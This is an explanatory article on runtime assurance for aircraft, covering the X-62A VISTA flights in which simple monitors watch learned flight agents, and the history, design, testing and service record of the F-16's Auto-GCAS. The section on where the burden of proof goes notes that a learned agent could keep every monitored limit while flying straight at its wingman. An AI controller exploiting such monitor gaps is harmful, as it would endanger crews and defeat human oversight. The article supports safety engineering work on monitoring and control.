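# Runtime assurance for AI pilots: the X-62 VISTA flights and the Auto-GCAS precedent

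## What runtime assurance is and why AI pilots need it

Runtime assurance is a way of operating a component that nobody can fully verify. A simpler, verifiable component monitors it and corrects or replaces it before the system breaks a safety limit. The US Air Force applies the method to fighter aircraft in two different arrangements.

In late 2022 the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) let machine-learned software fly the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 operated by the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Such software, called a learned agent, gets its behaviour from training, mostly by trial and error in simulation, instead of from rules written by engineers. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, a safety system from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits while the agent flies. When the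 aircraft nears a limit, the system disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" and in the same interview rated every test "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

The other arrangement guards against a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which the Air Force had begun to field on F-16s in the fall of 2014, predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and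 colleagues, 2021), a tutorial led from the Air Force Research Laboratory, opens with this dive as its example of the method. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) point out that Auto-GCAS contains no machine learning, and they treat the pilot as the black box.

### Why inspection and flying hours both fall short

A neural network controller is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Reinforcement learning, the usual training method for these agents, runs a task in simulation thousands to millions of times and adjusts the weights to earn more reward. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but nobody can tell from them how the aircraft will behave at a particular speed, attitude and distance from another jet. Hobbs and Li call the network effectively a black box even when every weight and connection is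 known, because the interactions among them are too complex for a person to follow.

Civil certification relies on design-time assurance, in which the developer shows, before the aircraft enters service, that each piece of software and hardware meets its requirements, and keeps the evidence. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of a standards working group, note in *ASTM F3269* that nobody can produce that evidence for some algorithms, because the mathematics is too complex or the work would cost too much. In the tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have formally verified some neural controllers, but judge that the complexity of such systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee.

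The remaining option is to fly the controller and count failures. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), the Air Force Research Laboratory's hazard analysis for a proposed flight test called Have Leash, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues write that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may take "hundreds of billions of hours of testing". They cite *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study in which Kalra and Paddock estimated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Reading those miles as hours inflates the estimate by a factor equal to the car's average speed in miles per hour, perhaps 25 or more. Even with the unit corrected, the figure concerns road casualties and can't be used to estimate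 how long a fighter would have to fly.

The reasoning behind the figure applies to aircraft better than the figure itself does. The rarer a failure has to be, the more operation it takes to show that it is that rare. Civil aviation sets the limit for catastrophic failures at about one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft flying nonstop would log fewer than 9,000 hours in a year. An experimental fighter over a test range does not have to meet the civil standard, but one aircraft and a few test campaigns could not demonstrate even a much looser one. Retraining adds to the problem because new weights make a new controller, and hours flown with the old one are at best indirect evidence about the new one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply sufficient evidence of safety for self-driving cars, and test-flying alone seems unlikely to do so for learned agents.

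### The parts and how they fit together

Runtime assurance relies on verifying the components around the network instead of the network itself. The primary controller, which may be a network or a person, proposes a command. A monitor checks the aircraft's state, and sometimes the command as well. A backup controller has a trusted control law or manoeuvre ready. Switching logic determines which controller's command reaches the control surfaces, and under what condition the primary controller regains control. The primary controller's command passes through unaltered as long as the monitor detects no problem.

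| Part | Auto-GCAS | X-62A with a learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | The human pilot | The learned agent |
| Monitor | Compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain | Compares the aircraft's state with more than 200 limits |
| Backup controller | Roll to wings level and a 5 g pull | Automatic stabilisation, then the safety pilot |
| Return of control | Automatic, once the flight path clears the terrain | The crew re-engage the agent |

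The monitor has the harder job of the trusted parts, because it has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, so it satisfies the safety constraint at that instant, and yet no driver and no braking system can save it. The useful test is whether the backup can still succeed. For a car at distance *d* from the wall, closing at speed *v*, with brakes that deliver a deceleration *a*, the condition is

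*d* ≥ *v*² / 2*a*.

At 100 miles an hour and 1 g of braking, the car needs about 330 feet to stop. A monitor can keep the car safe indefinitely by triggering the brakes at that distance or a little earlier, but it is useless if it waits for a violation.

An engineer can calculate this boundary in advance and store it for a car approaching a wall, but the calculation soon becomes intractable for an aircraft manoeuvring in three dimensions. Auto-GCAS instead simulates the backup manoeuvre repeatedly on board to predict where it would end. This uses computing power in flight, and the predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach.

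The braking condition depends on the car's position, speed and brakes, but not on the driver. If the condition holds and the brakes work, the car is safe whether an expert, a drunk person or a neural network is driving. The safety proof therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complicated, and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining the agent. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues specify in the Have Leash analysis a runtime assurance system "completely independent" of the primary control structure.

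A monitor that is independent of the agent still depends on other aircraft systems, and may well read the same sensors as the agent. If the inertial navigation unit wrongly reported that the aircraft was upside down, a ground-collision system that acted on that report would roll the aircraft inverted and pull it into the terrain. Auto-GCAS's designers added hardware and software checks on its inputs to rule out such failures.

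### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Runtime assurance is older than the current interest in neural networks. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to Seto and co-workers, who in 1998 proposed the name Simplex architecture for a control system with a trusted controller in reserve. In 2001 Sha applied the idea to aerospace with the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". In his design, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simple, high-assurance controller protects the system from it. Sha also had industrial uses in mind, including semiconductor manufacturing, where a bad controller wastes product without endangering lives. Clark and colleagues at the Air Force Research Laboratory applied the term run time assurance to the scheme in 2013.

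The standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for runtime assurance in 2017 and revised it in 2021 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), which ASTM lists as the active edition. The practice was written with civil approval of unmanned aircraft in mind, but it states that parts of it may suit crewed aircraft. It calls the primary controller the "complex function" and the backup controller the "recovery function".

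Some of its requirements apply to individual trusted parts. The designer must develop each part to the level of rigour that a safety assessment calls for, quantify every delay from sensor reading to completed recovery, and make sure that switching controllers does not itself upset the aircraft. The recovery function may accept only data checked by an additional part, the input manager, which discards impossible values and compares measurements with one another and with known physical behaviour. Nagarajan and colleagues report that, while the revision was in draft, the working group was debating whether the complex function's output should also pass through the input manager. In the published edition, it does so whenever the monitor uses that output.

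Other requirements concern the limits. ASTM distinguishes the outer bounds, which the system must never cross, from a trigger threshold some way inside them that activates the recovery function. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the runtime assurance system has failed, whatever the complex function did.

The designer must also work out the system's coverage, which is the set of operating conditions in which some monitor can detect trouble and some recovery function can deal with it. A monitor adds no coverage without a recovery function to trigger, and vice versa. The standard forbids using the system outside its coverage.

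### Switching, latched and filtering intervention

Runtime assurance designs differ in how they take control once the monitor triggers an intervention, and in when they return it. The Have Leash analysis sorts them into switching, latched and filtering approaches, following *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021).

A switching system replaces the primary controller's commands with a planned safety manoeuvre and restores the primary controller as soon as the danger condition ends. Suppose a learned agent descends toward the floor of its test airspace. The backup climbs until the aircraft is above the trigger height, and the agent immediately regains control. If the agent keeps commanding a descent, control may switch back and forth, making the aircraft repeatedly sink and climb near the floor. Engineers call this chattering,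 and ASTM advises designers to prevent it.

A latched system keeps the backup in charge until the aircraft meets a separate release condition. Auto-GCAS is latched in this sense, but only briefly, since it holds its pull-up until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground. The X-62A's safety trips latch more firmly, because the safety pilot keeps the aircraft until the crew choose to resume the test. (In the Have Leash analysis Hobbs and colleagues describe those trips as "switching". That is accurate about how the trips take control. By the release rule they latch.)

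A filtering system, or safety filter, keeps the primary controller connected and changes only its unsafe commands. If a learned agent flying as wingman commands a turn too tight to keep the minimum distance from its leader, the filter substitutes the nearest command that does keep it, perhaps the same turn at a shallower bank, and the agent continues flying. The ride is smoother and the interruption smaller, but the filter needs more computation and a mathematical model of the aircraft good enough to determine which commands are safe.

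### Where the burden of proof goes

Runtime assurance changes which parts of the system must be trusted, but it does not make the learned agent more trustworthy. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and the backup must reach the assurance level that the complex function's task would otherwise require. If the task calls for level A, the strictest grade in civil aviation, the monitor and backup need level A but the network does not. This is worthwhile when the trusted parts are much simpler than the agent. Engineers can analyse and test a wings-level roll and a pull-up exhaustively, or nearly so, but they can't do the same for an air-combat policy. For this reason, Hobbs and Li consider runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, at least until someone can prove properties of the networks directly.

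The trade holds only for the hazards that the monitor and the backup cover. Auto-GCAS protects against collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft. The Have Leash analysis describes the X-62A's trips as checks on quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip and airspeed, so an agent could in principle keep all of them within limits while flying straight at its wingman. A person or another system has to watch for that. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the designer must either build a monitor and a recovery for such a gap or prohibit operation there. ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design of the complex function, in this case the agent, and the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues likewise presents it as an addition to some prior confidence in the primary controller.

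Human pilots do not fit neatly into this scheme. In ASTM's worked example of a ground-collision system, the pilot is the unassured function despite being licensed, because a pilot may be disoriented or unconscious as the aircraft nears the ground. Auto-GCAS likewise exists to back up the pilot. Yet the standard also allows a human to serve as the recovery function, and the X-62A's safety pilot does that job as the last backup. No one can assign a human a level-A rating by analysis. The case for the X-62A therefore rests partly on the automatic trips and partly on the safety pilot's training and alertness, which the standard's methods of proof were never designed to assess.

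## How Auto-GCAS decides to take control of an F-16

Pilots have flown many undamaged F-16s into the ground, which the Air Force calls controlled flight into terrain. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also apply the term to collisions with water, trees and man-made obstacles. They include crashes by pilots who lose their sense of which way is up, enter a box canyon or start a manoeuvre too low to finish it. Mayer, in *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*, an Air Force account from around 2010, counts 87 aircraft and 69 lives lost this way since the F-16 entered service in 1979. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, gives 34 crashes and 24 deaths for 1992 to 2004.

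Engineers first tried warning the pilot. Amy Burns, who managed the collision-avoidance program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems before Auto-GCAS without any change in the accident rate per flight hour. Warnings cannot help an unconscious pilot, and these systems also went off too early and too often. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog et al., 1998) describes these nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the technology at the time, because pilots soon learned to ignore them or switched the systems off.

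Burns was describing the predecessors of her own system, and the magazine gives no accident rates. A flat rate could also hide some benefit if pilots were flying riskier missions over the same years. Trombetta (2016), in the Air Force Institute of Technology thesis *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests*, reports that the Navy's Terrain Awareness Warning System has also been credited with saving aircraft. That system uses stored terrain data to look ahead but leaves the pilot to fly the recovery. So a good warning can help an alert pilot. The case for taking control is strongest when the pilot isn't alert and can't ask for help.

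### From position to trigger

Auto-GCAS continually recalculates its recovery path and does not intervene while that path would still clear the ground, even if the aircraft is on course to hit it.

The calculation starts from the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, which come from GPS and the inertial navigation unit. The F-16 needed no additional sensors, according to *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a briefing by NASA's manager for the flight tests. A 1998 prototype also used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, to check the stored map against the terrain below. When the aircraft rolled inverted and lost the radar reading, the software used altitude from the inertial unit instead.

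The map is a grid of spot heights, called posts, which the pilot loads before takeoff. Posts are about 90 metres apart in the coarser standard format and 30 metres apart in the next finer one. Trombetta puts the vertical accuracy of the best worldwide data, which the Space Shuttle Endeavour gathered by radar in 2000, at 9 metres. Older data pieced together from many sources can be wrong by hundreds of feet, and in places by more than a thousand. If the map puts a ridge too low, the recovery starts too late, and if it puts the ridge too high, the pilot gets an unnecessary pull-up. The shuttle data tends to be too high over forests and cities, because the radar often measured treetops and roofs.

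The software simulates a recovery in stages, starting from the aircraft's current state. It assumes the aircraft carries on as before for a short delay, then models the autopilot rolling and pulling up, and finally projects the climb. The simulation accounts for the aircraft's mass, what it is carrying and the thrust available, since a jet loaded with bombs needs more room to recover than an unloaded one. The 1998 prototype also tracked fuel burn and allowed for the computer's processing delay.

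The software also reduces the terrain ahead to a two-dimensional profile that it can compare with that path. It scans a fan or circle of elevation posts around the predicted track, sorts them into bins by distance, and keeps only the highest post in each bin. A hill off to the left counts as though it stood directly in the way, so this step can make the system trigger early but not late.

The autopilot takes over when the predicted recovery path touches the terrain profile. Skoog's briefing calls for an allowance for uncertainty in both the path and the terrain. Altitude buffers provide part of that allowance. Fabara reports that engineers were still adjusting the buffers and the path prediction after 2010 to widen protection and reduce unnecessary activations.

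### The recovery and the pilot's override

Fabara describes the production recovery as an abrupt roll to upright, followed by a nominal 5 g pull until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an Aviation Week reporter's account of a flight in the 1998 prototype, which the enthusiast site F-16.net reproduces, gives more detail. If the aircraft was upside down with its nose low, the autopilot first pushed at negative 1 g to get the nose moving toward the sky. It then rolled at 180 degrees a second, began pulling soon after the wings passed vertical, and built up to 5 g at about 4 g per second. If the aircraft was too slow to reach 5 g, the autopilot pulled to the maximum angle of attack instead. On one demonstration, the push threw a data cartridge through the cover of its stowage case and into the canopy.

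Before the recovery, two chevrons moved toward each other on the head-up display, for five seconds by default, and met as the autopilot took over. Once the flight path pointed above the terrain, the system disengaged and a recorded voice called "You got it!" The prototype did not control the throttle, so another voice told the pilot to add power if the aircraft was too slow to climb.

Pilots wanted final control, and early versions let them override the autopilot completely. The engineers changed this after testing. Skoog, then the Air Force's test director, told a reporter that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery, but let him pull harder, up to the angle-of-attack limit. He could still cancel the manoeuvre with a paddle switch on the stick or by pushing the stick forward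 with 19 pounds of force.

In the fielded system, the pilot can end a recovery at any time and can pull harder than the system does. Burns said that the first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled off about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot alone would have. The magazine gives his lowest height as 1,680 feet in one place and just over 500 feet in another, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A disoriented pilot who knows he is in trouble can also start a similar recovery himself with the Pilot Activated Recovery System.

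### Why preventing collisions comes last

Skoog's briefing ranks the design criteria by priority, with preventing collisions last. Hobbs and Li point out that this order puts the system's purpose below not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce the itemised requirements in their tutorial, which show what each criterion meant in practice.

| Priority | Criterion | What it required |
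|---|---|---|
| First | Do no harm | No recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed, during aerial refuelling, at a very high angle of attack or at too low a speed. The pilot can interrupt. |
| Second | Do not impede the mission | No recovery during landing. The pilot can switch the system off or select the protection level. Terrain data must be good enough to avoid false triggers. |
| Third | Prevent collisions | A recovery that clears the terrain. |

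Under the first criterion, the autopilot may take over only if there is "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". So when a sensor fails, Auto-GCAS stops protecting the aircraft, and the pilot flies as he did before the system existed. This is a sensible way to fail if the pilot is usually competent, but it would be a poor one if the pilot were the main source of danger.

Whitcomb and colleagues rank avoiding false recoveries, or nuisances, above recovering the aircraft. A missed recovery can only happen on the rare flight when the pilot is about to crash, and it leaves him no worse off than he would have been without Auto-GCAS. A false recovery can happen at any minute of any flight, and could pull the aircraft up toward a wingman just above. Pilots who get too many false recoveries, even harmless ones, will also switch the system off and lose its protection.

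LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a study sponsored by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), take their definition of a nuisance from the standard for civil terrain warnings. A nuisance is an alert that is unnecessary or inappropriate in the circumstances, even though the system is working as designed. If the pilot would have to step in to stop an activation from becoming dangerous, they class it as an unsafe condition rather than a nuisance.

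### Measuring a nuisance

To avoid nuisance activations, engineers had to find out how late an alert pilot would pull up. They measured this in available reaction time, which is how much longer the pilot could delay a recovery and still succeed. Skoog's briefing describes time as a better measure than distance because it accounts for speed and dive angle. Five hundred feet is plenty of room in a shallow, slow dive, but an F-16 descending at 900 feet a second would cover it in little more than half a second.

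Test pilots flew toward the ground at many combinations of dive and bank angle and triggered a recovery when they were unwilling to go any further. According to Burns, they did so with about 1.5 seconds of available reaction time left. Her team then designed Auto-GCAS to activate with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. An alert pilot should therefore pull up before the system activates, so a pilot who hasn't has probably lost track of the ground.

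The 1.5 seconds is typical, but pilots vary. On one run at a mountainside in 1998, the reporter wanted to pull up about two seconds before the test pilot would have. Test pilots flying planned dives may also judge their limits differently from a squadron pilot lining up a strafing pass. The gap between 1.5 and 0.8 seconds leaves some room for such differences, though Burns does not say how the team chose that gap.

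Engineers also used low flights to check for nuisance activations. In the 1998 demonstration, with the minimum height set at 50 feet, test pilot Prosser flew at about 200 feet and 520 to 560 knots, popping over power lines and rolling inverted to pull down the far side of ridges. The system never intervened. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports that on the last research flight in 2010, a Lockheed engineer in the aircraft saw dirt kicking up off the desert floor but saw no nuisance activations. The system's own developers ran both demonstrations. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included testers who had worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems, write that military users still expect some nuisance activations.

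### A pull-out in numbers

How much height does a recovery need? Suppose an aircraft flies at constant speed *V*, with its path pointing at an angle γ below the horizon, and pulls a constant load factor *n*. The path curves upward at a rate of *g*(*n* − cos γ)/*V*, while the aircraft descends at *V* sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first, and adding up from the initial dive angle to level flight, gives the height lost:

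Δ*h* = (*V*²/*g*) · ln((*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)).

For *V* = 335 m/s (about 652 knots), a 55-degree dive and a 5 g pull, *V*²/*g* is about 11,440 metres and the logarithm is about 0.101, so the aircraft loses about 1,160 metres, or 3,800 feet. This excludes the height lost while reacting, rolling upright and building up to 5 g. Each second of delay adds about 900 feet, because that is how far the aircraft descends in a second.

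The Arizona student's recovery in 2016 is a rough check on the formula. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death*, which reprints Aviation Week's description of the cockpit video, says the recovery started at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft bottomed out at about 4,370 feet above sea level, and its lowest radar altimeter reading was 2,940 feet. If the two readings were taken at the same moment, the ground there was about 1,430 feet above sea level. The aircraft lost about 4,390 feet, 590 more than the formula gives. Two-thirds of a second of roll and delay would account for the difference.

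The agreement is partly luck. The description gives a dive angle of almost 50 degrees at an earlier point, but no angle for the moment of recovery. At 50 degrees the formula gives only 3,200 feet, which leaves about 1.4 seconds unexplained. The student also woke up and pulled harder than 5 g, which would have reduced the height lost. An F-16's head-up display can show different kinds of speed. If 652 knots was calibrated airspeed, which is lower than true airspeed at altitude, the true speed was nearer 720 knots and the formula gives about 4,600 feet.

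The starting height is harder to reconcile with Burns's figures. Over flat ground at 1,430 feet, the aircraft would have had 7,330 feet to spare at the start of the recovery. The pull takes 3,800 feet and a second of roll and delay takes 900, which leaves about 2,600 feet. That is nearly three seconds of available reaction time, several times what Burns says the system allows. The higher true speed would cut the excess to under two seconds. Generous buffers might explain the rest, or rising ground ahead might, because the aircraft covers about 1.4 miles forward during the pull-out alone and the software keeps the highest post in each distance bin. The published figures are not enough to determine the cause.

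One of the 1998 test runs fits better because its floor is known. Prosser simulated a pilot passing out in a turn, with an artificial floor 6,000 feet up for safety. The recovery began at 530 knots and 55 degrees nose-down, and the aircraft bottomed out 280 feet above the floor. At that speed and angle an F-16 descends at about 730 feet a second, so the margin was about 0.4 seconds, well inside the range Burns gives for the later design.

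The formula also shows why the recovery has to be violent. At 3 g, the same dive would take about 7,250 feet to recover from instead of 3,800, so the autopilot would have to start nearly four seconds earlier, long before most pilots would have pulled up themselves. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus among researchers that a nuisance-free intervention is "timely and aggressive", and the recovery has to be aggressive for the intervention to be timely.

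The F-16's software has only one escape manoeuvre, and it can use it late because of the aircraft's performance. Aircraft that cannot pull 5 g need another way to delay the escape safely. For large aircraft, Trombetta's thesis tested software that predicts three or five escape paths at once, waits until terrain blocks all of them, and flies the one that would hit last, while keeping a safety margin. LeClair and colleagues found signs that several escape directions could also limit nuisance activations in light aircraft, whose autopilots generally stay below 2 g.

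### Thirty years from research to the fleet

According to Mayer, the Air Force Research Laboratory began work on automatic ground collision avoidance in 1984. Most of the development was done on a research F-16 called AFTI (Advanced Fighter Technology Integration). Skoog's briefing lists 22 years of work, more than 40 evaluation pilots and over 2,500 automatic recoveries for that aircraft. In 1995 the system prevented the loss of the research aircraft.

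*All terrain ground collision avoidance and maneuvering terrain following* (Barfield, Probert and Browning, 1992) described a version that worked from a digital terrain database. The prototype that the Aviation Week reporter flew came out of a joint program with Sweden, which was considering the technology for its Gripen fighter (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998, *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program*). The team flew more than 350 test manoeuvres in 29 flights that fall. The reporter judged the system about 95 per cent ready, but no one had funded a production version.

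In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accident rates. In 2005 the Pentagon set a goal of cutting controlled flight into terrain by 75 per cent, and the working group looking for a way to do it recommended Auto-GCAS. General Donald Hoffman, who headed Air Force Materiel Command, later described the episode as a case study in getting "perhaps an unwilling customer" to accept a technology whose value the statistics had already shown.

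The test program that followed used a newer F-16D. According to Skoog's briefing, the plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, inverted flight and different weapon loads. Over smooth terrain, crews simulated every run before flying it. They started with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time and reduced it to 3, 2 and then 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if they grew uncomfortable. Staff in a ground control room monitored altitude, dive, bank and airspeed and could call an abort.

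Under that plan, crews never flew the smooth-terrain collision runs down to the 0.25 to 0.8 second margins at which the fielded system acts. Evidence for the final second would have had to come from simulation, which engineers could check against flights at longer margins. This is a reasonable way to protect test crews, but it means the safety case depends partly on the simulation's accuracy.

The research phase ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 141 flight hours. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base counted more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, while Fabara puts the number at more than 2,000. Production testing began at Edwards in the fall of 2011, and in September 2014 the Air Force started installing the system on its Block 40 and 50 F-16s as a software update. Older F-16s had analog flight controls with no software to modify, so engineers added digital processor cards. The F-22 program adopted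 the recovery manoeuvre but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude. The Air Force had expected to equip the F-35 around 2024, but Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the company and the program office finished flight testing in 2018 and planned to begin fielding in June 2019.

The United States may not have been the first to field automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16. *F-16 E/F Automatic Terrain Following Development* (Flynn, 2009), a presentation by a Lockheed test pilot, lists it among the features of the F-16E/F, a model built for the United Arab Emirates. It is unclear from the slides how closely that version resembled the American one.

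### What "certified" means for Auto-GCAS

The Air Force approves the airworthiness of its own aircraft, so "certified" here does not mean that an outside regulator such as the FAA examined the system. MITRE, a research organisation that advises the government, describes this process in a report on collision avoidance for drones. Engineers tailor the standard airworthiness criteria to the aircraft and the change they are making, then collect evidence on whether the aircraft meets them. The criteria come from a Department of Defense handbook, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2008), which describes them as qualitative and says it should not be cited as a requirement.

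Under that process, "certified" means the Air Force judged an F-16 running the new software fit to fly. The public accounts of Auto-GCAS give little detail on how it reached that judgment. Fabara, Air Force Magazine and Lockheed Martin describe tests and a software release, but none names the approving official, the safety analysis or the probability of failure that the Air Force accepted.

If all of Fabara's 2,000 recoveries succeeded and were a fair sample of real emergencies, which scripted dives are not, they would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 670 with 95 per cent confidence. That is good enough for a system that acts only when the alternative is a crash. False activations are harder to rule out because the system is armed for almost the whole of every flight. Even 141 hours without one would rule out only a rate above about one per 47 hours. The argument that Auto-GCAS does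 no harm must therefore rest mainly on the checks built into the software and on analysis of how its inputs can fail.

LeClair and colleagues propose a way for the FAA to approve a system similar to Auto-GCAS on light aircraft, though their report is not FAA policy. They flew an experimental version for 61 hours and found few nuisances but also "critical deficiencies" in the software. Under their proposal, the FAA would accept a small probability that the system will cause a collision and weigh it against the crashes it would prevent, as regulators already do for the systems that keep airliners from hitting each other. Every command would also go through an ordinary autopilot that limits how sharply the aircraft can manoeuvre, so that a single fault in the collision software can't drive the controls to their limits. The F-16 can't rely on the same protection because its recovery requires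 a roll and pull far beyond what a civil autopilot would allow.

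## Auto-GCAS in service: saves, limits and pilots' trust

Auto-GCAS was designed for pilots who don't know they are about to crash, and squadron service adds these cases to the deliberate dives that alert pilots flew in the test program. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports that by November 2022 the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 11 F-16s and three F-22s. Colonel Matthew Crowell, the center's chief of aviation safety, said 15 people were alive because of it. These appear to be the latest dated official figures.

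### The student pilot over Arizona

The best-documented save is the Arizona student's, which Edwards Air Force Base dates to 5 May 2016. The main official accounts are Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, from the Air Force's magazine, and Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, written after the student and his instructor visited the test squadron that August. The Air Force has identified the student only by his call sign, Ocho. He came from an allied country and was learning to fly the F-16 with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron in Tucson. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, flew the other aircraft in their practice dogfight.

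Ocho rolled, started to pull and followed O'Sullivan with his eyes. The turn exceeded 8 g, which drained the blood from his brain. Most pilots notice their vision narrowing first, which warns them. Ocho told the testers that he always got that warning but didn't get it that day.

*In the Seat With AGCAS*, by the retired F-16 pilot Jaros (2016), reproduces a timeline of the dive. O'Sullivan called for a recovery as the student passed 12,320 feet at 587 knots. He called again two seconds later, when the student was at 10,800 feet with the nose 55 degrees below the horizon. Auto-GCAS took over just under two seconds after that, during O'Sullivan's third call.

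Ocho woke to the word "recover". He told NASA engineers, in remarks reprinted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, that he first thought he was waking up in bed. He was confused for about a second, then saw the ground and pulled, but the aircraft had already begun its recovery. O'Sullivan was relieved to see the jet come out of its dive, but he couldn't tell whether the software or the student had done it until he saw the head-up display recording after the flight.

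### Counting saves

Investigators face a harder version of O'Sullivan's question, because they have to judge what would have happened without the system. It very probably saved Ocho, but this is not proven. Going by the rough published figures for his recovery, a pull-up two or three seconds later might still have cleared flat ground. He could conceivably have managed that alone, but he would have had to wake at the same moment, realise that he was upside down, roll and pull up within those two or three seconds.

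On 8 December 2025, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), the pilot of a Taiwanese F-16V passed out in a high-g manoeuvre and the jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. His wingman called him repeatedly until he woke, pulled up and flew home. The jet did not have Auto-GCAS. If it had, and the system had acted before the pilot recovered, investigators would probably have counted a save.

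The Safety Center's review can take up to three months while investigators gather data, its spokesman Keith Wright said in a 2020 Military.com report that Asia Times relayed. Lockheed Martin normally analyses F-16 activations as well. The two organisations disagree about the F-22: the Safety Center counts all three events, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one over Alaska, according to Popular Science's 2022 article *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

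| Event | When the system acted | Lowest point | Who flew the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | 1,540 feet above the sea, descending 9,400 feet a minute | 1,430 feet above the sea | The pilot, after a warning |
| Alaska, June 2020 | 13,520 feet above sea level, inverted, about 600 mph | About 2,600 feet above the ground | Auto-GCAS |
| Pacific, March 2021 | 4,520 feet above the sea, 42 degrees nose-down, about 800 mph | 1,730 feet above the sea | Auto-GCAS |

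Lockheed Martin said it followed the judgment of the Pentagon's safety office, which had reviewed the mishap reports and interviewed the pilots. Lockheed also lacked the onboard data for its usual analysis. The Safety Center reviewed the same events with the F-22 program office and reached the opposite conclusion. It acknowledged that the F-22's version leaves more room for interpretation, because the system acts to keep the aircraft above a minimum altitude that the pilot sets and does not respond to the terrain itself.

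The Pacific case illustrates the difficulty. At that speed and dive angle, a 5 g pull takes about 2,660 feet, close to the 2,790 feet the aircraft lost. It was descending at about 785 feet a second and had 1,730 feet left at the bottom of the pull, so the system acted with roughly 2.2 seconds to spare, more than the 1.5 seconds that test pilots typically left. The F-22 pilot, who was searching for the other aircraft, might still have looked down in time. The Gulf of Mexico case is weaker evidence for automatic control because the software only sounded an alert. The Safety Center counted it because the pilot was disoriented and would probably have descended below his 1,000-foot floor or hit the water.

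The F-16 totals differ mostly because they date from different times. Military Aerospace reported eight pilots saved in 2019. In the summer of 2020, Wright reported nine aircraft and ten people, since one aircraft was a two-seater. The Safety Center was then still reviewing a July incident from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* later gave ten aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020, so the Safety Center probably confirmed the Nellis case.

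The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. That matches the F-16 part of the Safety Center's 2022 count, which was 15 people including three F-22 pilots. Lockheed Martin lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots on an undated page whose other text dates from about 2019. The total must be newer than that text, because the Safety Center had counted only nine aircraft by mid-2020. The extra aircraft could be an F-16 saved after November 2022, or the one F-22 save that Lockheed Martin accepts, mislabelled as an F-16.

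### The 98 percent forecast

The Air Force Research Laboratory writes that Auto-GCAS "can prevent 98 percent" of fatal F-16 ground collisions. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) write more cautiously that the designers meant the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical incidents. The figure is therefore a design goal based on past crashes, not a success rate from service.

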